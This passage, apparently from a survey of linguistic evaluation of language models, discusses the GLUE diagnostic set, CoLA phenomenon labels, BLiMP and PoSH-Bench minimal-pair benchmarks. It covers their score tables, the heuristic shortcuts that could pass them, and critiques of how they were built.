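Most of the baselines were versions of a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. The others were existing methods for turning a sentence into a list of numbers, the simplest of which averages the numbers for its words, and most of them did worse on the diagnostic set. Some of the BiLSTMs add attention, which lets the network compare every word of the premise with every word of the hypothesis. Some add word representations from ELMo, which come from language models, or from CoVe, which come from an English-to-German translation system. Wang and colleagues trained each version on the 393,000 pairs of MNLI and then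 ran it on the diagnostic set. Five of these models scored as follows (R3 × 100):

| Model | All items | Universal | Morphological negation | Double negation | Coreference | Restrictivity | Downward monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 21 | 70 | 53 | 4 | 21 | −15 | 12 |
| with ELMo | 20 | 70 | 20 | 42 | 33 | −26 | −3 |
| with CoVe | 21 | 71 | 47 | −1 | 33 | −15 | 8 |
| with attention | 25 | 50 | 47 | 21 | 38 | −8 | −3 |
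| with attention and ELMo | 28 | 85 | 20 | 42 | 33 | −26 | −3 |

The overall scores differ by at most 8 points between models, while the scores within a single model run from −26 to 85. All five models do well on universal statements, and Wang and colleagues think that noticing a word like *all* is often enough. Models with ELMo score much better on double negation, which they explain by saying that a language model learns that *not bad* and *okay* appear in similar places. They say that CoVe also helps to some degree, but in this table the plain BiLSTM scores 4 on double negation and the version with CoVe scores −1.

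How far can one trust these numbers? Many of them repeat. Three models score exactly 33 on coreference, and three score exactly −3 on downward monotone items. The two models with ELMo have the same score in five of the six fine categories, although they are 8 points apart overall. Two different models would hardly ever tie on a category with hundreds of items, so the ties suggest that the fine categories are small. (Five ties out of six is a lot even for small categories, and a copying mistake in the table is possible.)

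Wang and colleagues publish item counts only for the four broad categories. The only finer count is in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019), which reports 93 items on monotonicity across three fine categories, an average of 31 each. It gives the size of the whole set as 1,650, which doesn't match the 1,100 in the GLUE paper.

With so few items, a single answer can change the score a lot. If a category has 30 items, ten for each of the three answers, and a model gives each answer ten times and gets 15 items right, its R3 is (15 × 30 − 300) / (900 − 300) = 0.25. With one more item right, its R3 is 0.30. So a gap of 5 points in the table may reflect a single item, and the 15-point gap on downward monotone items between the plain BiLSTM and the models with attention may reflect about three.

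### The downward-monotone error

Monotonicity describes how replacing a phrase with a more general or more specific one affects entailment. *I have a pet squirrel* entails *I have a pet*, so the phrase after *a* can be replaced by a more general one, and linguists call this position upward monotone. *I have no pet squirrels* does not entail *I have no pets*, but it does entail *I have no happy pet squirrels*. The phrase after *no* can therefore be replaced by a more specific one, and the position is downward monotone. *Exactly one* allows neither replacement. The directions are easy to confuse, and the appendix to the GLUE paper once mistakenly states that "pet" entails "pet squirrel".

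Wang and colleagues examined the predictions of the models with attention and found that these models did react to such replacements, but treated every position as upward monotone. Such a model has learned that replacing *squirrel* with *pet* is valid, so it accepts the inference from *no pet squirrels* to *no pets*. This evidence is better than the scores because it identifies a particular wrong rule and doesn't depend on a difference of three items.

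Yanaka and colleagues then tested the same error on a much larger scale with their Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), which has 5,382 pairs. For about three quarters of them, crowd workers made one phrase of a sentence more specific, and other workers checked the result. The researchers kept only the 3,354 pairs out of 15,339 for which all three checkers gave the answer that the theory predicts, and swapped premise and hypothesis in some of these to get more. The other quarter comes from linguistics publications, FraCaS and the GLUE diagnostic set.

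Yanaka and colleagues tested several models, including BERT, a pretrained network that Google released in 2018. After training on MNLI, BERT got 82.7% of the upward items right but only 22.8% of the downward ones. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 63.3% on the downward items, so BERT was applying the upward rule where it doesn't hold rather than guessing. When they added automatically generated monotonicity examples to the training data, accuracy rose to 70.3% on downward items but fell to 76.0% on upward ones.

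They conclude that accuracy depends on which direction is more common in the training set, and that the models may not capture how a word like *no* relates to the phrase it governs. The first conclusion seems right. But a model that had merely switched to the opposite rule would have failed on upward items, and this one got about three quarters of each kind right. So at least part of the original failure came from the training data, not from a limit of the network.

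The monotonicity items also show that the tags are incomplete. The hummingbird pair is a downward inference, since *never* allows the step from *a hummingbird* to the more specific *a hummingbird not flying*, yet "downward monotone" is not among its labels. Wang and colleagues say they don't always tag such items, because so many inferences depend on monotonicity that the category would lose its meaning. The score for "downward monotone" therefore covers only some of the downward inferences in the set, and an item can involve a phenomenon without being labelled for it.

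### CoLA with phenomenon labels

CoLA, a collection of example sentences from linguistics publications, originally recorded only whether each sentence was acceptable. *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2019) added phenomenon labels, called features, to the 1,043 sentences of the development set, the part researchers use for analysis and tuning. It groups 59 minor features under 13 major ones, and a sentence has a major feature if it has any of the minor features under it.

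| Major feature | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 87 | *Bo ate an apple* |
| Predicates | 256 | *Bo is awake* |
| Adjuncts (optional modifiers) | 226 | *Bo sang with Jo* |
| Argument types | 428 | *Bo voted for Jones* |
| Argument alternations | 421 | *I baked Bo a cake* |
| Binding | 121 | *Bo loves himself* |
| Questions and relative clauses | 222 | *I know who you are* |
| Complement clauses | 190 | *I think Bo's crazy* |
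| Auxiliaries | 340 | *I can win* |
| Infinitives | 170 | *Bo wants to win* |
| Nouns and adjectives | 278 | *Bo ate mud pie* |
| Sentence-level syntax | 286 | *Apparently, it's raining* |
| Determiners | 178 | *two of the boys* |

The appendix has 15 major and 63 minor features. Unlike the main text, it includes imperatives (12 sentences) and violations (145 sentences). Violations are missing or extra words, wrong inflections and clashes of meaning. Warstadt and Bowman don't explain why the main text leaves these features out. They may have left out violations because every sentence with that label is presumably unacceptable, which would make it impossible to calculate a useful MCC.

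They report an average of 3.22 major features per sentence. This fits the longer list of 15 features, whose counts add up to 3,360. The average for the 13 features in the table is 3.07.

One of the two authors, who has training in formal linguistics, did all the labelling. The features were developed during a trial on several hundred other CoLA sentences. A single annotator is likely to be consistent, but there is no measure of agreement between annotators, and a second linguist might have labelled some sentences differently.

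A feature marks that a construction is present in the sentence, not that it decides whether the sentence is acceptable. The unacceptable *Us love they* is labelled "simple" because it consists of a verb with two plain noun phrases, but its error is in the form of the pronouns. The appendix lists *Which hat did Mike quip that she never wore?* as an example of a temporal modifier because of *never*, but most linguists would say that it is bad because English speakers resist moving a question word out of a clause that follows a verb like *quip*. If a model wrongly accepts the sentence, the mistake lowers its score on temporal modifiers. GLUE's tags are closer to what a tester wants, since the experts edited each pair to bring out a particular phenomenon.

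### Why the labels go together

A sentence can have several features, and some features tend to occur together. Warstadt and Bowman measured this with MCC, which can compare any two yes-or-no columns, not just answers with a key. Of the 1,953 pairs of minor features, 60 have a correlation of at least 0.2, and 15 of those have one of at least 0.5. They describe three causes of these correlations.

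Some features overlap by definition. An expletive is a word like *there* in *There are birds singing*, which fills the subject position without referring to anything. Every expletive counts as an added argument, so the two features have a correlation of 0.558.

Other correlations come from the grammar of English. A main-clause question normally needs an auxiliary verb in front of the subject, so questions and auxiliaries are correlated (0.273). No selection of real English sentences would remove this correlation completely.

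The most awkward correlations come from the publications that CoLA draws on. One is a 1995 article by Sandra Chung, William Ladusaw and James McCloskey about sluicing, which leaves out all of an embedded question except the question word, as in *I saw someone, but I don't know who*. The article contributed so many sentences of this type that embedded questions and ellipsis are strongly correlated in the whole set. These sentences probably also explain much of the correlation between coordination and ellipsis (0.634), since the typical example joins two clauses with *but*.

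These correlations limit what a profile can show. If a model handled embedded questions, ellipsis and coordination well except when they occur together in sluicing, its scores on all three would drop, and a reader of the profile would see three weaknesses instead of one. Warstadt and Bowman accept this limitation in order to use sentences from the linguistics literature, which lets researchers connect the results directly to what linguists have written about the same examples.

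### Results for BERT, GPT and the BiLSTM

Warstadt and Bowman compared OpenAI's first GPT model, the large version of BERT, and the BiLSTM that had been the best system in the original CoLA paper. The BiLSTM was the weakest of the three. All three models first had to be trained on CoLA's acceptable and unacceptable sentences. This training adjusted the whole network for GPT and BERT, but only a small classifier on top of the network for the BiLSTM. They trained each model 20 times from different random starting points.

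On CoLA's test set, the BiLSTM had an average MCC of 0.320, GPT 0.528 and BERT 0.582, while human judges averaged 0.697. BERT's average leaves out the five of its 20 runs that failed completely and scored 0. Leaving them out is reasonable, since anyone training such a model would notice the failure and start again, but including them would lower BERT's average to about 0.44, below GPT's.

All three models did best on simple sentences. Their scores on sentences with unusual argument structure, such as passives and *I baked Bo a cake*, were close to their overall scores, though later results on BLiMP suggested a different conclusion about argument structure. Questions were hard for all three models. Sentences with embedded questions or relative clauses were harder than sentences with ordinary embedded clauses, probably because a question word can be far from the place in the sentence where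 it belongs.

GPT and BERT had their largest lead over the BiLSTM on sentences that connect distant words, such as those with reflexives (*Bo tries to love himself*) or phrases out of their usual place (*Bo practiced on the train an important presentation*). Warstadt and Bowman suggest that this is because GPT and BERT use self-attention, which relates every word to every other word regardless of distance. On optional modifiers, the BiLSTM did about as well as GPT and BERT.

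These comparisons deserve some caution because some rest on few sentences. Warstadt and Bowman say they don't discuss features with fewer than 50 sentences, which excludes 26 of the 59 minor features, including islands, which have 22. But they cite particles (*Bo looked the word up*) as an example of the BiLSTM keeping up, and only 33 sentences have that feature. The results for reflexives come from 60 sentences and those for displaced phrases from 56, just above the minimum.

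The scores of GPT and BERT also fell steadily as sentences got longer, and sentences with more constructions in them are usually longer. Questions may therefore be hard for the models partly because they are long. Warstadt and Bowman call their results "purely correlational" and say that the way to find out is to generate sentences in which the construction changes while length and vocabulary stay the same. They also note that a low score may reflect what the network learned from the CoLA training sentences rather than what it learned in pretraining.

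### Descendants and the missing standard

Several later benchmarks include a diagnostic set in the style of GLUE. The set in ALUE, an Arabic benchmark from 2021, has 1,147 pairs in five broad categories, with quantification as a category of its own. It adds fine categories that matter in Arabic, such as topicalisation, which moves a phrase to the front of the sentence. The set in CLUE, a Chinese benchmark, has nine categories and no finer level.

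A good example in ALUE tests whether a model can work out what a *with* phrase belongs to in sentences that look alike. *I ate pizza with olives* entails *I ate olives*, but *I ate pizza with some friends* does not entail *I ate some friends*. However, in the sample that AL Jallad and colleagues reprint, the step from *I ate pizza* to *I ate pizza with some friends* is also labelled "entailment". This is surely a mistake, because the speaker may have eaten alone.

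Researchers have also translated existing test items. XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, includes an English test set machine-translated into 40 languages, but the paper warns that the translations are noisy and should not be treated as ground truth.

Experts have also labelled existing sets. Adversarial NLI is a corpus that people and models produced together over several rounds, with items meant to be hard for models. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela labelled all of its development sets by hand. Their labels describe the kinds of inference responsible for the correct answer, so they avoid the problem of *Us love they* in CoLA, where the label is unrelated to the reason for the answer.

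AL Jallad and colleagues compared the categories of these sets and found no shared category names and no standard list of phenomena. The table shows how four of the sets categorize a few phenomena.

| Phenomenon | FraCaS | GLUE | ALUE | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphora | Broad category | Under predicate-argument structure | Under predicate-argument structure | Broad category |
| Quantifiers | Broad category | Split between lexical semantics and logic | Split between lexical semantics and quantification | No category |
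| Negation | No category | Under logic | Under logic | Broad category |
| Comparatives | Broad category | No category | No category | Broad category |
| Time | Broad category | Under logic | No category | Broad category |
| Common sense | No category | Under knowledge | Under knowledge | Broad category |

To compare a model's "logic" score in GLUE with a result from CLUE, a researcher would have to combine several CLUE categories by hand, and the combination would still not match. AL Jallad and colleagues propose that linguists supervise work to build one global hierarchy, similar to an ISO standard in industry.

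Such comparisons are easy to get wrong, as their own survey shows. It lists 50 CLUE items on ellipsis, 24 on adjectives and 54 on verbs, but none of these is among the nine categories it gives for CLUE, so the counts seem to be in the wrong rows. It also marks SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as having no diagnostic set, although SuperGLUE kept GLUE's.

A common list of names would help, but it would not be enough, because two sets can use the same name for different things. Yanaka and colleagues found that FraCaS and GLUE both sort items into upward and downward monotone, but by different criteria. In FraCaS, an item is upward if the hypothesis has a broader phrase than the premise. In GLUE, the label depends on the phrase's position. For example, the step from *No delegate finished the report on time* to *No delegate finished the report* is invalid. The item is upward by the FraCaS criterion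 because the phrase gets broader, but downward by GLUE's because *no* governs the phrase. A standard would have to include definitions as well as names, and someone would have to check that annotators apply them in the same way.

### Scores after 2018

Models improved quickly on GLUE as a whole. By early July 2019 the best system averaged 88.4 on the nine main tasks, above the estimate of 87.1 for people without special training. On the diagnostic set, however, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report in *SuperGLUE* that the best R3 was 0.42, up from 0.28 a year earlier but still about half the human score of 0.80. Systems had improved a lot on double negation, but restrictivity was still hard, and some systems scored below chance on disjunction and downward monotone items.

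SuperGLUE kept the diagnostic set but, because it does not include the three-answer task MNLI, it merged "neutral" and "contradiction" and scored the set with ordinary MCC. For a new estimate of human performance, crowd workers first practised on examples from another inference task, then five of them answered each of 100 sampled items. Their majority vote was right 88% of the time, an MCC of 0.77. BERT's MCC was 0.23 after training on the 2,500 inference examples that SuperGLUE provides, and 0.38 when it was trained on MNLI first. The pretrained network was the same in both cases, so the score depends heavily on the examples used to train a model on the task.

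All these results date from 2018 and 2019, and they don't show how the far more capable models of 2026 would do. The gains of the first year, together with BERT's recovery on downward items after extra training, suggest that models could learn to handle even the worst categories. A current model trained on text from the web may have seen some of the test sentences, because annotated CoLA and its labels have been free to download since 2019 and samples of the GLUE set appear with their answers in other papers. A score above 0.80 on the GLUE set would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers who set the human baseline did not always agree with the answer key. A model that matched the key more closely than they did might understand the sentences better, or it might only have learned the judgements of the people who wrote the key.

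## Sentence pairs generated from templates: BLiMP and its critics

Warstadt and Bowman ended their study of CoLA by recommending sentences that differ only in construction. The usual way to produce many such sentences is to write a template, a sentence pattern with slots, and have a program fill the slots from a word list. A linguist writes each template for one contrast, so the template determines each pair's phenomenon label and which sentence is the good one. Experts don't have to read the finished sentences and decide what they test, as they did for GLUE and CoLA. The labels are correct as long as the template and the word list contain no mistakes.

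In 2018 Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen used templates to test language models on subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items (NPIs), words like *any* and *ever*. They argued for comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which became the standard scoring rule. The LSTMs they tested (networks that read a sentence word by word) largely failed on NPIs. Marvin and Linzen's word list had fewer than 200 entries. Linzen and two other colleagues had earlier taken sentences from Wikipedia and switched the verb between singular and plural, which gives far more varied sentences but works only for agreement.

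### Filling a template

BLiMP, the set of 67,000 pairs that includes *The cats annoy Tim*, combines templates with a much larger vocabulary. Warstadt and colleagues annotated over 3,000 words with the grammatical and semantic features that the templates need. A noun's features include its number and whether it refers to something animate. A verb's features include which of 11 classes it belongs to, based on the kinds of object or clause it can take.

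One of the NPI pairs is *The truck has clearly tipped over* and *The truck has ever tipped over*. The program builds a pair like this roughly as follows:

1. It draws a noun phrase for the subject, here *the truck*.
2. It draws any verb that suits the subject, here *tip over*. This verb needs no object. If the program had drawn a verb that takes an object or a clause, it would have generated that as well.
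3. It adds an auxiliary that agrees with the subject, *has*, and puts the verb in the matching form.
4. It writes the sentence twice, once with an ordinary adverb and once with *ever*.

The program repeats this until it has 1,000 pairs. Different verbs give the pairs different structures, but the two sentences in a pair differ only in the adverb. The second sentence is bad because nothing in it permits *ever*.

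The guarantee holds only if the annotations are right. *Rose wasn't boasting Mark* counts as bad because the verb *boast* normally takes no object, but Warstadt and colleagues point out that *The spa boasts 10 pools* is good English. *Katherine can't help himself* is bad only if Katherine is a woman, which the set assumes from stereotyped pairings of names and genders. The set also contains bugs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used some of the paradigms, had to exclude six pairs whose two sentences are identical. No model can get such a pair right, because its two sentences are equally probable. Crowd workers judged a sample from every paradigm, which guards against templates that are wrong throughout but will miss most single bad pairs.

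### What fits in a minimal pair

Warstadt and colleagues required the two sentences of a pair to have the same number of vocabulary entries and to differ in at most one of them. Some pairs use the same words in a different order, such as *Which bikes is John fixing?* and *Which is John fixing bikes?* Because *visit* and *drop by* each count as one entry, some pairs differ in length by a word, though generally not in a way that favours the good or the bad sentence.

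These requirements exclude a good deal of grammar. Ellipsis, or leaving words out, normally makes a sentence shorter, so BLiMP tests only a special case inside noun phrases, where the same words can be rearranged. For example, the good sentence *Brad passed one big museum and Eva passed several* is paired with the bad sentence *Brad passed one museum and Eva passed several big*.

Sentence pairs leave out two of the three classic principles of binding, the relation between a pronoun and the phrase it refers to, for a different reason. Principle A requires a reflexive like *himself* to refer to something nearby, and a pair can show this: *Carlos said that Lori helped him* is good and *Carlos said that Lori helped himself* is bad. Principle B forbids an ordinary pronoun from referring to something that near, so *Lori helped her* is bad if *her* means Lori but good if it means anyone else. The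 text doesn't show who *her* refers to, so there is no bad sentence to put in the pair. Principle C, which concerns names, has the same problem.

To test irregular verb forms, BLiMP uses bad sentences such as *Aaron broken the unicycle*. It avoids the more obvious mistake, *breaked*, because some models have a fixed word list without forms like that.

BLiMP covers most of the topics that recur in the syntax textbooks Warstadt and colleagues surveyed and that fit into minimal pairs. The number of paradigms per phenomenon depended mainly on how many variations a template allows. Agreement between determiner and noun has eight paradigms because there are three two-way choices: whether the pair changes the noun (*that chair*, *that chairs*) or the determiner, whether the noun is regular or irregular, and whether an adjective stands between them. Ellipsis has two paradigms. The three kinds of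 agreement make up 16 of the 67 paradigms, almost a quarter.

### Scores in 2020 and since

The table gives the number of paradigms in each phenomenon and the percentage of pairs that several models and individual crowd workers got right. The first three models are from the original paper. The 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, using counts from 3.1 billion tokens of news. The LSTM was trained on 83 million tokens of Wikipedia, and the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on roughly 8 billion tokens of web text. The last column is the average that White and Arase report for seven open models on their version of BLiMP, regenerated with common words. The seven are base models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, with up to 72 billion parameters.

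| Phenomenon | Paradigms | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | Crowd workers | Seven recent models (regenerated pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 2 | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 97.6 |
| Argument structure | 9 | 71.9 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 73.1 |
| Binding | 7 | 64.4 | 73.5 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |
| Control and raising | 5 | 68.5 | 67.0 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 74.3 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 8 | 70.0 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 92.2 | 92.5 |
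| Ellipsis | 2 | 36.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 85.0 | 81.0 |
| Filler-gap | 7 | 60.2 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 | 72.9 |
| Irregular forms | 2 | 79.5 | 89.1 | 84.1 | 97.0 | 88.6 |
| Islands | 8 | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 | 62.8 |
| NPI licensing | 7 | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 | 75.6 |
| Quantifiers | 4 | 53.5 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 | 74.9 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 6 | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 | 83.4 |
| All | 67 | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 | 77.5 |

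(White and Arase list two of the argument-structure paradigms under a separate heading. The 73.1 puts them back.)

In 2020 the models were strongest on agreement, where GPT-2 was within about two points of the crowd workers or ahead of them, and weakest on islands, where only GPT-2 was clearly above chance. They were also surprisingly weak on argument structure, which Warstadt and Bowman had found no harder than average on CoLA. Warstadt and colleagues explain that the CoLA models had first trained on CoLA sentences, many of which are about argument structure. One paradigm lowers GPT-2's average for argument structure, which would be 82% without it. This paradigm contrasts verbs that take an object with verbs that don't (*toured that art gallery*, *coped that art gallery*), and GPT-2 got 49% on it while the 5-gram model got 91%.

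Warstadt and colleagues also retrained the LSTM and another network, Transformer-XL, on samples of different sizes. Each doubling of the data added about 6.2 points on anaphor agreement for the LSTM and 5.5 for Transformer-XL, but only about 0.4 on islands for either. Extrapolating these trends, they estimated that both networks would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to reach human level on the hardest phenomena. The estimate was already a poor guide to other models. At 0.4 points per doubling, the increase from Transformer-XL's 103 million tokens to GPT-2's 8 billion should have raised the island score from 48.4% to about 51%, but GPT-2 scored 70.6%.

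Models much larger than GPT-2 have still not solved BLiMP when scored this way. On the original 67,000 pairs, the seven models that White and Arase tested score between 78.4% and 81.9%, no better than GPT-2. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scores 80.1%. Much smaller models have done better. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) collects results from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words. The best entry it lists, a hybrid called GPT-BERT that can use the words on both sides of a gap, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million.

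Llama 70B surely knows more English than a model trained on 100 million words, so its raw probabilities must reflect a lot besides grammar. White and Arase's other results support this. When they asked the instruction-tuned, 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 whether each sentence was acceptable, it got 88.3% of the regenerated pairs right, compared with 58.9% when they scored it by raw probability. The plateau on BLiMP therefore reflects the scoring rule as well as the models.

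### What a phenomenon average can hide

A filler-gap dependency links a question word to the place where the missing phrase would otherwise stand. In *Nina has learned who most men sound like*, there is a gap after *like*, and *who* fills it. If *that* replaces *who*, the gap has no filler and the sentence is bad. If there is no gap, the pattern reverses, so that *that* is good and *who* is bad. Four of BLiMP's seven filler-gap paradigms test this. Here are their scores from 2020, in percent:

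| Gap? | Good sentence | Bad sentence has | LSTM | GPT-2 | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | *Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad* | *who* | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| No, longer distance | *Christina forgot that all plays that win worry Dana* | *who* | 97 | 94 | 92 |
| Yes | *Nina has learned who most men sound like* | *that* | 43 | 56 | 77 |
| Yes, longer distance | *Martin did find out what every cashier that shouldn't drink wore* | *that* | 14 | 56 | 75 |

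A program that always chose *that* would get the first two rows right and the last two wrong. The LSTM comes close to this pattern but still averages 73.9% on the filler-gap pairs. GPT-2 averages 81.3% but is barely above chance on the pairs with a gap. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that the models had not clearly learned the relation between a question word and its gap, because a model that had learned it would do well on all four rows.

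Later models still have this problem. The seven that White and Arase tested average 39.5% and 33.9% on the two original paradigms with a gap, worse than GPT-2. On the regenerated pairs, they score above 90% on five filler-gap paradigms but 24.7% and 13.5% on the other two, so the 72.9% average is far from the score on any one paradigm. Asking the models for a yes-or-no judgement raises the two low scores only to 51.6% and 36.0%, so the use of raw probabilities does not fully explain them.

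An average near 50% can be similarly misleading, because the model may not be guessing. The LSTM averaged 51.7% on NPIs, but its accuracy rounded to 100% on one paradigm and was 2% on another. In the second paradigm, the good sentence is a question (*Should Monica ever grin?*) and the bad one is a statement (*Monica should ever grin*). The LSTM almost always gave the statement the higher probability, probably because statements are more common in Wikipedia, and *ever* had no visible effect on the result.

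Models also have trouble with agreement when an attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject, stands between the subject and its verb, as *Cheryl* does in *The sisters who met Cheryl bake*. GPT-2's accuracy was 22 points lower with an attractor than without one, and the recent models lose a median of 22 points on the original pairs with a relative clause like this one. The average stays high because four of the six subject-verb paradigms have no attractor.

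### Solving the pairs without grammar

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, object to the templates themselves. A template can produce any number of sentences, but they all have essentially the same structure, so a model may pass with a rule that has nothing to do with grammar. In the two subject-verb paradigms with an attractor, for instance, the subject is always the first noun. A program that makes the verb agree with the first noun will succeed on these and on the other four subject-verb paradigms. It would fail on *In the garden the sisters bake*, but the set contains no sentences of that kind. The anaphor-agreement paradigms are simpler still, since only one noun comes before the reflexive.

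Vázquez Martínez and colleagues tested the objection in two ways. First, they compared BabyBERTa, a small neural model trained on about 5 million words of speech to children, with two 5-gram models, one trained on the words of the same transcripts and the other on their parts of speech. At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 21 or 23 of the 67 BLiMP paradigms (the paper gives both figures), and on 11 of the 23 in Zorro, a simpler set that BabyBERTa's developers had modelled on BLiMP. If a pair counts as solved whenever either 5-gram model gets it right, the two together beat BabyBERTa on 48 BLiMP paradigms. That figure deserves little weight, because guessing twice at random on each pair would solve 75% of them under the same rule, and the researchers themselves say the comparison isn't fair.

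They also wrote a simple rule by hand for each paradigm, using only features such as a word's position or whether a certain word occurs. One Zorro paradigm about islands can be solved perfectly by choosing the sentence whose third-last word is *the*. The rules averaged 94.0% on Zorro. On BLiMP, they solved 14 paradigms perfectly and averaged 84.4%, which is higher than GPT-2's average.

This shows that a high score is possible without knowledge of sentence structure, but not that language models get their scores this way. The researchers wrote each rule after seeing which sentences were good, whereas a model never trains on BLiMP and would have to pick up the rule from ordinary text. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues don't claim that the models use such rules, only that the possibility is difficult to exclude.

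White and Arase's rare-word pairs help rule out one shortcut, remembering which words often occur together. In the original BLiMP, 9.3% of the pairs of grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, never occur in a large corpus of American English. In the version with very rare words, 86.3% never occur there, but average accuracy is only 3.7 points lower. Familiar word pairs can even mislead a model. In a sentence about a lieutenant *who had shoved most sergeants*, the correct *has* comes right after *sergeants*, where *have* looks natural. Accuracy on the paradigm with this kind of attractor rose from 66.3% to 74.7% when the words became very rare. The rare-word pairs don't rule out the first-noun rule, which works as well with rare words as with common ones.

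Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also say that the benchmarks mix knowledge of individual words, including which verbs take an object, with knowledge of general rules. White and Arase's results support this. With very rare words, accuracy on one passive paradigm fell from 80.4% to 65.8%, since a model must know that a cashier can be *disliked* but not *flirted*, while accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose by 2.5 points. A score for "argument structure" thus depends partly on vocabulary, and adding it to an agreement score gives a total that is hard to interpret as knowledge of grammar.

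BLiMP also uses its vocabulary of "over 3,000 words" unevenly. White and Arase found 2,607 different nouns, verbs and adjectives in the finished sentences, but some occur so often that together they are only as varied as 441 equally frequent words.

### Implausible sentences

The program checks that a verb suits its subject and object, but only by broad categories, so it also produces sentences like *Sam ran around some glaciers*. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues found similarly implausible sentences in Zorro, where one paradigm opens with *the lie on the foot is flat*. Warstadt and colleagues had already argued that both sentences of a pair will be equally implausible, so any difference in probability must come from the grammatical contrast. The critics reply that nobody can rule out an interaction between implausibility and grammar. They cite Jon Sprouse and colleagues, who found that implausible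 meanings may affect people's judgements even when people choose between two sentences.

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences isolates grammar only when both express the same message. BLiMP's agreement pairs meet this condition well. *Sam run around some glaciers*, for example, is exactly as odd in meaning as its grammatical counterpart. Pairs that change a noun or a verb meet it less well. *Amanda was respected by some picture* is worse than *Amanda was respected by some waitresses* only because it is implausible. *Aaron breaks the glass* and *Aaron appeared the glass* would describe different events even if both were grammatical.

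White and Arase sorted the pairs within each paradigm by how often their word combinations occur in the corpus. Accuracy was only slightly lower for the quarter with the least familiar combinations (75.8%) than for the quarter with the most familiar (78.0%). Scores on single paradigms can change much more when the pairs are regenerated. On the paradigm that contrasts *Julia wasn't fun to talk to* with *Julia wasn't unlikely to talk to*, the seven models average 71.0% on the original pairs and 46.8% on the regenerated ones, although both sets use common words. White and Arase give the example of *All girls are tedious to treasure*, which is paired with a bad sentence that contains the very familiar words *supposed to*. So BLiMP's answer holds up fairly well for the overall score, but a low score on one paradigm may be due to the word list.

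Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend the hand-written LI-Adger dataset instead. It covers 519 types of sentence from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and a syntax textbook by David Adger. Each type has eight plausible sentences, which many native speakers have rated on a scale. The models fell further short of people on the dataset's 2,391 minimal pairs than they did on BLiMP. When the score was corrected for sentence length and word frequency, a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, did as well as BabyBERTa.

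The eight versions of each sentence also show how consistent people and models are in their ratings. People's ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations within a type, and those of the neural models by 0.45 to 0.55. The two-word model without the correction came closest to people, at 0.33, but it is clearly not human-like, so consistency alone is weak evidence that a model judges sentences as people do. The dataset also has no phenomenon labels, as its advocates mention, which is a more basic drawback for anyone who wants a profile by phenomenon.

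### PoSH-Bench: rules that children rarely hear examples of

Later builders kept the templates but took more care with what goes into them. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) built PoSH-Bench to study the long-disputed argument from the poverty of the stimulus. According to this argument, which many linguists accept, children hear too few examples of certain rules to learn them from experience, and so must be born with some knowledge of grammar. Bazin and colleagues note that BLiMP is not well suited to testing this argument because its phenomena are likely to appear in any large sample of text.

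PoSH-Bench has four phenomena in nine categories, with 500 pairs in each.

| Phenomenon | Categories | Good sentence | Bad sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 3 | *Will the man who the boy did see leave?* | *Did the man who the boy see will leave?* |
| Islands | 3 | *Who did he trust after seeing Jack?* | *Who did he trust Jack after seeing?* |
| Binding | 2 | *The boy said the girl likes herself* | *The boy said the girl likes himself* |
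| *Wanna* | 1 | *When do you wanna laugh?* | *Who do you wanna laugh?* |

The last row concerns a limit on contraction. *Who do you want to laugh?* is good English, but speakers don't shorten *want to* when the question word is the subject of the second verb.

Yang and colleagues used at least two templates per category. They drew all the words from a list of 1,950 that are common in both Wikipedia and a corpus resembling what children hear, so that no model would fail because of an unfamiliar word. They then checked the pairs by hand in two rounds and revised those with unnatural word combinations or with verbs that work both with and without an object, which removes the *boast* problem. To test the quality of the pairs, they asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which sentence in each was grammatical. Its lowest score across the nine categories was 91.6%, on *wanna*.

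Yang and colleagues trained small models on 10 to 100 million words and scored them by probability. For some, they first removed every sentence from the training text that directly illustrates the rules for questions and binding. Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and its successors, still scored above chance on all four phenomena after 10 million words, though only just on binding (52.8%) and questions (55.7%). This weakens the claim that nobody could learn such rules without inborn grammar. Yet the models also learned more slowly than children. On binding they reached about 73% with 100 million words, while children in an earlier study had reached 89% by about the age of six. (The children did a different task, so the comparison is loose.)

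Averages hide as much variation here as in BLiMP. The transformers trained on 10 million words average 68.2% on islands, but they score 93.7% on one type of island, 73.5% on another and 37.4% on the third, in which the question word comes out of a relative clause. Those trained on 100 million words average 73% on binding, with 91.1% on pairs like the one in the table and 55.1% on pairs like *The boy said the girl's dad likes himself*, where the bad sentence has *herself*.

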